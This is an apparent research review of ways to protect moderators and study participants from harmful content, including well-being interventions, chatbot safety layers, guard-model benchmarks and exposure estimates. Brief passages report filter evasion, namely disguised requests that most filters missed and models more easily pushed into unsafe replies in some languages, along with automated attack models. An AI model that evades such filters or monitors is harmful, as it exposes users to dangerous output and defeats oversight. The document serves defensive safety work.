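A Bayes factor above 1 favours an effect, and one below 1 favours no effect. By the usual convention, a value below 0.1 is strong evidence for no effect, and one between 0.1 and 0.33 is moderate evidence. Lewitzka and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 0.05 for negative mood, which means the data were 20 times as likely if altering the images made no difference as if it did. The values were 0.06 for positive mood, 0.04 for anxiety and 0.10 for the number of intrusions.

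To get the odds that the treatment works, we multiply the Bayes factor by the odds we would have given beforehand. Someone who thought an effect on mood was as likely as not would now give odds of 0.05 to 1, or a probability of about 5%. Someone who had been fairly confident, at 4 to 1, would now give odds of 0.2 to 1, or about 17%.

The calculation also depends on how large we expect any effect to be. The researchers had no good basis for a specific guess, so they used a default setting. If that setting gives a lot of weight to large effects, a small real benefit can look much like no benefit. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from these fixed changes, but weaker evidence against a small one.

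### Does expecting a benefit create one?

Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that expectation explains some of the earlier positive results. Google's moderators had already worked with ordinary images, so they knew the images had been turned grey and could guess why. Someone who expects grey images to be easier may report feeling better even if the images affect them just as much.

Their second study tested this idea by letting 365 people choose how to see the images. Seventy percent chose unaltered images, and about half of those people said they wanted to judge accurately. Sixteen percent chose grey images and 14% chose blurred ones, mostly hoping that these would affect them less.

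Among people who chose altered images, 68% of those who chose grey and 51% of those who chose a blur said in their own words that it had reduced the images' impact. But their anxiety rose as much as other participants', and they had about as many intrusions (8.8 on average, compared with 9.2). Their negative mood rose slightly less, but this could easily be due to chance (*p* = .113). They also found their intrusions more distressing, perhaps because sensitive people were more likely to choose altered images.

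Expectation clearly affected what people said about the tool, but it didn't clearly improve their mood or anxiety scores, so it may not explain the earlier gains. Those gains may instead have come from control over each image, since the slider let people decide again for every picture, while Lewitzka and colleagues offered a single choice for the whole task. An adjustable blur is still worth offering, especially as it doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, but researchers shouldn't assume that it prevents distress.

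### Softening hateful text

Blurring a sentence makes it unreadable, so text needs a different approach. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that covers the name of the group a comment attacks and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to replace insults with milder phrases. For example, in a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", the tool covered "women" and changed "downfall" to "embarrassing moment".

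Eighty people, most with no moderation experience, played moderators for an invented Korean news site. They decided whether to keep or delete 100 comments, half of them hate speech. The first of four groups of 20 saw the original comments, the second saw them with the targets hidden, and the third saw them in softer wording. The fourth saw them with both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

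| Average result | Original comments | Hidden targets | Softer wording | Both, with originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Mood before and after (−24 to 24) | 12.0, then 2.0 | 10.7, then 2.7 | 10.4, then 0.2 | 10.4, then −0.3 |
| Fatigue before and after (higher is worse) | 2.6, then 9.1 | 2.3, then 6.2 | 2.8, then 8.4 | 3.8, then 10.5 |
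| Decisions that matched the dataset's labels | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

People rated the altered comments as less severe, and three-quarters of the softer-wording group agreed that the tool had protected their mental well-being. But mood and fatigue worsened in every group, and the groups didn't differ significantly in mood, fatigue or accuracy.

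The lower severity ratings are consistent with the mood scores because people were rating the words on the screen, which were milder. People with softer wording spent 44% longer on the task, partly because they tried to guess the original comment, and this extra time may have cancelled out some of the benefit. Park and colleagues suggest that both the longer exposure and the effort of guessing could have tired people. In line with this, the group with hidden targets took no longer than the first group, and its mood and fatigue worsened least, though these differences could be due to chance.

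They also suggest that the session was too short for a benefit to appear, but the small groups are at least as big a problem. With 20 people in each, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Making 100 decisions in a row could also lower mood, and changing the wording would not prevent that.

In the interviews, people may have praised the tool partly out of politeness to the researchers who had built it. But they also described benefits that the mood scale didn't measure. Some feared that reading hateful opinions would gradually change their own, and said the altered comments made this less likely. One person thought that an attack on their own gender would hurt less if the tool hid the target. Others liked having a moment to prepare before they revealed the original comment. A longer study could test whether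 the tool helps keep people's opinions from changing by measuring their attitudes to the targeted groups before and after the task.

Softening the text is a poor choice for collecting toxicity ratings because it changes what people are rating. A classifier trained on those ratings would learn to underestimate how toxic readers find the original comments. Softening may be acceptable for simple decisions to keep or delete comments, but some participants regretted keeping comments once they learned that the tool had hidden a slur. The researchers also selected and checked the trial's comments in advance. With a live chatbot, software would have to find the offensive words and would sometimes miss them.

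### Breaks with pleasant pictures

Two studies of showing people pleasant images during a task reached opposite conclusions. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 280 crowdworkers answered questions about ten videos of car crashes. The researchers compared six measures for reducing negative emotions with no measure, with 40 people in each group. Without any measure, six of ten negative emotions rose significantly. When short clips of landscapes, baby animals and similar subjects appeared between the crashes, only irritability did. Messages telling people that their work would help to prevent accidents had worse results than no measure, as nine negative emotions rose.

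The researchers also turned the crash videos into cartoons. No negative emotion rose significantly with the cartoons, but people scored only 13.2 out of 30 on the questions, compared with 22.4 for the original videos. Grey and blurred videos made little difference to mood, as in the experiment with still images.

Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, found no benefit from showing people pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks. Their 387 participants, nearly all of them current or former moderators, looked for racism, sexism and threats in text posts for about 45 minutes. After every 20 posts, they had a 30-second break in which they saw either a picture or only the words "Take a break!" The pictures made no significant difference to people with two years' experience or less. Among those with more experience, people who saw pictures were more tired and more distressed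 than those who saw only the words. The differences in distress were fairly large (*d* = 0.64 for animals and 0.77 for landscapes).

Cook and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which the study tested. Doing nothing may be more restful, though that doesn't explain why only experienced moderators were worse off. Seeing a kitten might remind those moderators of the innocent people they are trying to protect, adding to a tiredness that comes from years of caring for others. Or the contrast with the kitten might make the next racist post seem worse.

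Each study also has flaws that could have produced its result. Lee and colleagues compared each group's mood before and after the task but didn't compare the groups directly. One group's rise can be statistically significant while another's narrowly misses significance, even if the two are nearly the same size. They also showed the last pleasant clip after the final crash, just before people rated their mood, so the scores may reflect the clip more than any protection during the work. Cook and colleagues measured fatigue and distress only at the end. An error in the original survey design prevented proper random assignment, so participants chose one of three links labelled as options, and the groups may have differed from the start.

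Most study participants have never worked as moderators, and neither result is a good reason to add pictures to their breaks. An empty break is simpler. Neither study compared breaks with no breaks, so they can't show how much a break helps. Park and colleagues mention a standard recommendation of 7.5 minutes' rest after 50 minutes, but it comes from research on ordinary computer work.

### An 18-month resilience programme

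Training people to handle stress takes more than a single session. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) is the longest study. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, employed the moderators, ran the programme and evaluated it with its own research team. Licensed professionals and trained coaches used activities like games and role play to teach skills such as calming the nervous system and managing one's inner voice. Sessions took place during paid working time, and attendance was 80–90%.

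Only 131 of the 311 moderators who started the study completed a third survey. The researchers couldn't tell whether the others had left the company, ignored the survey or joined too late to reach it. The surveys ran for 18 months, but the 131 moderators took their first and third surveys only about 11 months apart on average.

| Average score among the 131 | First survey | Second survey | Third survey | Change from first to third |
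|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 | Not significant |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 | Small rise |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 | Small fall |
| Satisfaction from helping people (10–50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 | Small fall |

The study can't prove that the programme kept secondary traumatic stress stable. Savio and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also say the stable level underlines the programme's protective effect. The study had no comparison group, so stress might have stayed just as stable without the programme. The company also screens applicants for resilience before hiring them, which could explain why moderators scored well from the start.

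Dropout may also have made the results look better. From the published averages, we can calculate that the 180 people without a third survey began with slightly more secondary traumatic stress than the 131 who stayed (21.8 against 20.2). The difference is small, but in the direction we would expect if struggling participants were more likely to leave.

The researchers argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the programme for comparison. The concern is reasonable, but it assumes that the programme works, which is what a trial would test. The company could introduce the programme to some teams a few months before others, so that everyone eventually takes part. It could also compare two programmes, as the researchers suggest.

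### Which measures suit which setting

For a one-hour study, the most useful measures are cheap and let participants control what they see. Images can stay blurred until participants hover over them, and text can stay covered until they open it, with a button to skip it. Researchers can also allow short paid breaks. Cook and colleagues also offered a guided meditation and a list of free mental health resources at the end, which is sensible even though they didn't test whether either helped. If the material is severe, researchers can screen applicants for trauma symptoms, as the Korean red-teaming study did.

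They should also measure mood before and after the task, because participants' praise for a tool isn't reliable evidence that it protected them. A resilience course would be excessive for an hour's exposure, and participants would have no time to practise the skills.

People who do this work every week need support that only employers can provide, including limits on daily exposure, paid time to recover, confidential counselling and the chance to move to other work without losing income. The evidence that formal services reduce distress is weak. Moderators who used one company's well-being service had slightly less secondary trauma but were no less distressed overall. That is a reason to test and improve these services rather than withdraw them. Employers should keep surveying the same people and try to follow up with those who leave.

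Crowdworkers can build up long-term exposure across many short jobs. Someone might label hateful text for a different researcher every day, and each researcher would see only an hour of work that seems harmless. Only the platform could add up those hours, so it would be best placed to set a limit or suggest a break.

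## Content filters: how they work and how much exposure they remove

Most people who take part in chatbot studies don't need to see harmful output, and a content filter can keep much of it away from them. A content filter is software that scores prompts or replies and blocks, hides or replaces those above a threshold. If a filter catches 90% of harmful replies, a participant's chance of seeing one falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. But filters vary a lot in accuracy. In recent tests, some missed a third or more of the harmful items, and one flagged most of the harmless ones.

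### The layers, from training data to human review

Developers can remove toxic text from the data used to train a language model. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested this on C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored each page with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and trained models only on pages below a threshold. The strictest threshold removed 78% of the pages. Each model then continued each prompt 25 times. With the strictest filter, at least one continuation still scored as toxic for 17% of harmless prompts, down from 44% without filtering, and for 41% of toxic prompts, down from 87%.

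Companies also train the model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. OpenAI tests this training with its other filters switched off, on conversations that earlier models handled badly. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on its safety tests, and refused fewer harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave bad replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

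A company can improve a model's behaviour without retraining it by adding instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. The safety instructions on Anthropic's own chat website made Mythos 5.1 better at handling harmful requests. Anthropic found that replies about suicide and self-harm had worsened with the earlier Mythos 5, and largely fixed this by changing the website's system prompt. Researchers often connect their own software directly to a model, which leaves out those instructions, so they should write their own and test them before recruiting participants.

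The next two layers check what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both for an image generator. A language model first refuses requests that break the rules. A second model, the monitor, then checks the text, any uploaded pictures, and the finished image before the user sees it. A prompt check does little to protect a participant who gets a harmful reply to an innocent question, but an output check can catch that reply. With a text chatbot, the software has to hold the reply back until the check is complete, or the participant may read harmful text before the check catches it.

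Welbl and colleagues also tested an output check. Their software generated up to four continuations and used the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the least toxic of the four if none did. With the original model, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 5%, and the share of toxic prompts that did so fell from 87% to 31%. The check reduced these shares more than the strictest filtering of the training data did, and it didn't require a new model. Using both reduced the shares to 1% and 8%.

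Finally, people can review the messages that the software flags. This is usually too slow for a live conversation, and it moves the exposure from participants to reviewers. It can also fail when there are too few reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a simulation of human and automated review of Twitter posts, based on the reported numbers of moderators. In the simulation, moderation prevented an average of only 24.5% of exposure to hate speech in the six languages with staffing figures. A small study has far fewer messages to check, so its researchers could read every flagged message between sessions and stop the study if they found a serious problem.

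### How a classifier scores a text

Developers build a classifier from texts that people have labelled, such as those the Kenyan workers labelled for OpenAI. Training adjusts the classifier's internal settings until its scores come close to the labels. Welbl and colleagues trained theirs on the share of raters who called each comment toxic, so a comment that half of them found toxic should score about 0.5. Many newer filters are guard models, which are language models trained to judge text. A guard model labels a reply "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as the score.

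A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks. Lowering the blocking threshold raises both. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that, on one group of questions from specialised fields, a filter called Aegis-Guard caught 31.4% of the harmful items at a 1% false positive rate and 77.1% at a 5% rate.

The scores themselves can be misleading. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number *T*:

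adjusted score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*/*T*^), where *z* = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

For the most overconfident model, the best value of *T* was 9.0, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.62. A researcher who blocked only replies that this model rated at least 99% likely to be harmful would have blocked some that had only about a 62% chance of being harmful. But the correction keeps texts in the same order by score, so it can't make a model better at telling harmful text from harmless text.

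### A worked example

Suppose 100 participants each see 40 replies, and 1 reply in 200 is harmful. Of these 4,000 replies, 20 are harmful and 3,980 are harmless. The filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| Result | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that participants see | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless replies that the filter blocks | 0 | About 80 |
| A participant's chance of seeing at least one harmful reply | 18% | 2% |

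The chances in the last row come from this formula:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*(1 − *r*))^*n*^

Here *h* is the share of replies that are harmful, *r* is the filter's recall and *n* is the number of replies each person sees. The probability that a reply is harmful and gets past the filter is *h*(1 − *r*), which is 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. The chance of seeing at least one harmful reply in 40 is therefore 1 − 0.9995^40, or about 2%. Without a filter, *r* is 0 and the chance is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%.

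Only 18 of the roughly 98 replies this filter blocks are harmful, because harmless replies are much more common than harmful ones. The filter would block at least one harmless reply for 55% of participants. That may not matter in a study about holidays, but it could ruin a study of how people converse with a chatbot.

Even when the risk for each person is low, the chance that at least one of the 100 participants sees a harmful reply is 1 − 0.9995^4000, or about 86%. The researchers should therefore plan how to help anyone who does, and keep the warning and the follow-up message even with a filter in place.

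The filter's threshold strongly affects how many harmful and harmless replies it blocks. With the recall that Aegis-Guard achieved at a 1% false positive rate, the filter would catch only about 6 of the 20 harmful replies and block 40 harmless ones. At a 5% rate, it would catch about 15 harmful replies and block 199 harmless ones.

### When harmful replies come in clusters

The formula assumes that replies are independent, so that one harmful reply doesn't make another more likely, but this isn't true of real conversations. Someone who talks about suicide is more likely to get a harmful reply about it, and a filter that misses one such reply may miss similar ones for the same reason.

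Suppose that 10 of the 100 participants talk about self-harm and receive 16 of the 20 harmful replies, so that one in 25 of the replies they get is harmful. If the filter catches only half of these, each of the 10 people has about a 55% chance of seeing at least one. If it catches 90% of the other four harmful replies, the average chance for all 100 participants is still only about 6%. The people most likely to see harmful replies may also be the people those replies would hurt most, so researchers should estimate the risk separately for each sensitive subject that participants are likely to raise.

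Harm can also build up over a conversation in which no single message looks dangerous. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention becomes clear only from the whole exchange. A filter that scores one message at a time could miss the danger.

### Using the estimate in a consent form

The result can go into a consent form in plain words, such as "We expect about 2 in every 100 people to see a harmful reply." This is an estimate of how many people will see such a reply, which may differ from how many will be distressed by it.

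A filter's advertised recall may come from texts quite unlike the study's, so researchers can forecast exposure better by running a pilot with the filter switched on and counting the harmful replies that get through. If a pilot of *N* independent replies contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *N*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 500 clean replies, the rate could be 0.6%, which would give someone who sees 40 replies a 21% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. To support a claim that this chance is at most 2%, the researchers would need about 6,000 clean replies.

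A pilot of that size is practical if software sends the prompts, but the researchers have to write prompts that resemble what participants will say. If they run a smaller pilot, they should report the higher figure or say that they don't know the rate precisely.

### How well current filters do

Hu's test covered roughly 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests, and about half of the items were harmful. It included the six general-purpose models, four guard models and some reference models from other sources. The table shows six of the models that are not dedicated guards.

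| Model used as a moderator | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% |

None of the filters comes close to 90% recall with only 2% false positives. The test items were harder to classify than ordinary conversation, since some of the tests include harmless questions that look dangerous or harmful questions that are disguised. Most of the filters are also small models from 2024, so the best current ones may do better.

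On average, the four guards wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models did, but two of them missed many harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four kinds of harm, so it missed many items it was never meant to catch. A researcher worried about self-harm should check that a guard covers it before looking at average scores.

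Choosing between such models means deciding how much worse a missed harmful item is than a wrongly blocked one. Hu uses this formula for the average cost per item:

cost = (1 − *π*) × false positive rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of items that are harmful, 0.005 in the worked example, and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful block. Gemma, which misses little, is then better than OLMo only if *λ* is at least 74. It could well be that high, because a wrongly blocked reply wastes a few seconds and a reply that encourages suicide could do much more damage. But a chatbot that withheld more than a quarter of its harmless replies would be very frustrating to use, so neither model would suit a live study.

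Replies can be harder to judge than requests. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write test items in 13 language settings, based on rules in 17 AI laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some requests broke a rule openly, and others hid the problem in professional language. The replies were written to be borderline, so the unsafe ones broke a rule without sounding malicious. Each cell in the table gives recall, then the false positive rate.

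| Filter | Open requests | Disguised requests | Borderline replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94%, 27% | 72%, 0% | 44%, 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67%, 22% | 21%, 2% | 24%, 17% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44%, 6% | 4%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30%, 4% | 16%, 1% | 3%, 13% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% |

Many of the rules concern how companies should develop and use AI, and OpenAI's service has no category for them, so these results don't mean that it lets 99% of hate speech through. The guard at the top of the table also had an advantage, because Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with each item. Even their own guard, which they trained on similar requests, caught only 49% of the unsafe replies. A polite reply that gives dangerous advice could pass most of these filters, and users of ordinary chatbots complain about bad advice more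 than about insults.

People can also word requests so that filters miss them. Nine of the 11 existing filters caught fewer than a fifth of the requests that Zhao and colleagues had altered for this purpose. This matters mainly in red-teaming, since participants in an ordinary study have little reason to evade the filters.

### Other languages

A filter that works well in English may work badly in another language. *Exstill* (2026), a report by the makers of a competing guard, compares four public guards on 72,229 items in six languages. It uses F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). On prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese, Llama Guard 4 scored 56.3 and the other three scored between 83.4 and 88.3. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, every family of guards scored highest in English.

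Filters can also wrongly block more harmless text in languages other than English. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a filter for Polish, reports that multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16–17% of Polish prompts under their own rules. At a 16% error rate, the filter in the worked example would block about 640 harmless replies instead of 80.

The chatbot itself can be less safe in English, however. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of the 61 model configurations tested in 10 languages were easier to push into unsafe replies in English than in languages with little training data. So researchers can't assume that a pilot that was safe in English will be safe in another language, or that a problem in one language will appear in all of them.

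### Images

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. The table gives results for the larger of its two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

| Category | Safe image made | Request or image blocked | Harmful image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
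| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| All categories tested | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

How much each layer reduces exposure depends on the category of content. The model usually made a harmless picture in response to hateful prompts, so the filters had little to block. Protection from sexual images depended almost entirely on the filters, so a fault in them would expose people to far more sexual images than hateful ones.

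The differences in the last column are too small to mean much. These percentages could come from as few as 193 sexual prompts and 265 self-harm prompts, with one sexual image and three self-harm images getting through. OpenAI also used prompts meant to produce harmful images, so an ordinary user would see such images much less often. The company doesn't report how many harmless requests the filters blocked.

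Other image generators scored much lower on a different test, though the prompts differed, so the rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives a safe rate of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, with violent and disturbing images the main weakness. The two generators also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts in ways that made the pictures milder, while Seedream either blocked the request or produced something highly toxic. Two filters with the same recall could therefore expose participants to images that differ greatly in how disturbing they are.

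*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a guard that examines pictures. It rarely flagged harmless diagrams or illustrated exam questions, but it more often wrongly flagged scanned documents, which can resemble private information. A study in which participants upload letters or forms should test how often its guard wrongly flags them.

### Harmless text about marginalised groups

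Toxicity scores can fall a long way without an equal benefit to readers. When Welbl and colleagues combined their methods, the automatic scores fell almost to zero, and people also judged the output less toxic than before. But after the strongest measures, raters often disagreed with the classifier about the few texts it still scored as highly toxic, so lowering the score further would mostly have removed text that people didn't consider toxic.

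Filters can also remove harmless text. Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher toxicity scores to text that mentions certain groups, because words like "gay" appear often in the abusive comments in their training data. They also give higher scores to African American English. Welbl and colleagues found that their methods for reducing toxicity made the model worse at producing text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, even when the text was positive.

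Later work suggests this problem has lasted. Park and colleagues cite research in which commercial filters wrongly flagged posts that argue against hate speech, because such posts use much of the same language. They also cite evidence that reducing wrongful blocking often makes a filter miss more harmful content, and vice versa. In Hu's test, two of the general-purpose models flagged a harmless sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo did not flag a demand, containing no slur, to keep disabled children out of public schools.

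A filter can therefore treat study participants unequally. A gay participant who mentions a partner may get more blocked replies than other participants, and may reasonably take them as a judgement on their life. The extra blocking also distorts the results, because that person has in effect used a worse chatbot. Before the study, researchers could write harmless messages about each group they plan to recruit and compare how often the filter blocks them across groups.

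Filters designed for dangers other than reader distress can also interfere with a study. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed some questions about subjects such as cybersecurity to an older model. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Some participants could therefore get answers from a different model than the one being studied.

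### Studies that need harmful output

Researchers who study harmful output can't filter out all of it, but they can filter out the kinds their study doesn't need. Researchers studying sexist replies, for example, could block descriptions of suicide.

Researchers can also use a classifier to choose which texts annotators read, but this may increase the annotators' exposure. Welbl and colleagues gave their annotators extra texts with high toxicity scores, then adjusted the results to correct for this. This makes good use of each rating, but annotators' work can become more toxic as the models they test become safer. Researchers should calculate how many high-scoring texts they need and show annotators no more than that.

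Another option is to let the classifier decide the clear cases and give people only the uncertain ones. Hu tested what happens when people review the half of the items that a model is least confident about. Gemma's error rate was 8.4% on the items left to it, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo still got 24.7% of the items left to it wrong, because it was often confident when wrong. With a good model, people could read half as much and might avoid some of the most extreme texts, which should be the easiest to classify. But the researchers would not learn how people react to the texts that the model handled.

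### Automated testers and graders

AI models now do some of the testing that used to expose people to toxic content. OpenAI uses other models to attack GPT-6 Astra, including some that adapt to its answers over several turns. In one set of tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that wasn't used in Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks. Software can also grade the results, as it did for the image generator, although OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may contain errors.

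Those errors can be large when harm is rare. Suppose a grader with the same accuracy as the filter in the worked example checks all 4,000 unfiltered replies. It flags 18 harmful ones and about 80 harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 2.4% when the true rate is 0.5%. If we know the grader's recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, we can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

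The correction is sensitive to small errors in *f* because *f* is larger than the rate we are trying to measure. If *f* were really 1.5% and we assumed 2%, the corrected rate would be close to zero. It would be safer for a trained member of the research team to read the 98 flagged replies, which involves far less exposure than reading all 4,000.

Graders also make predictable mistakes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that language models caught most unsafe texts in standard tests, but often overreacted to surface features of the wording under one of the criteria. Meta has begun to replace human reviewers of social media posts with AI, and *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports similar complaints. Employees said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove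 posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. Both could be right, since accuracy can improve on average while getting worse in a particular language.

Keeping only the texts that several AI graders agree on can exclude those that people would disagree on. Zhao and colleagues had five models label every item and kept only those on which at least four agreed. Human annotators then checked a sample and agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. The sample was 80 items in each of the 13 language settings, or 1,040 from a collection of 51,000. This saved people a lot of reading, although ten people read each sampled item, for a total of 10,400 readings. The rule also removed texts that the models disagreed on, which may have included some that people would disagree on too, such as remarks that insult members of a group but seem harmless to outsiders.

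Companies still pay people for some of this work. Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that its contracts with the platforms include standards for worker wellness.
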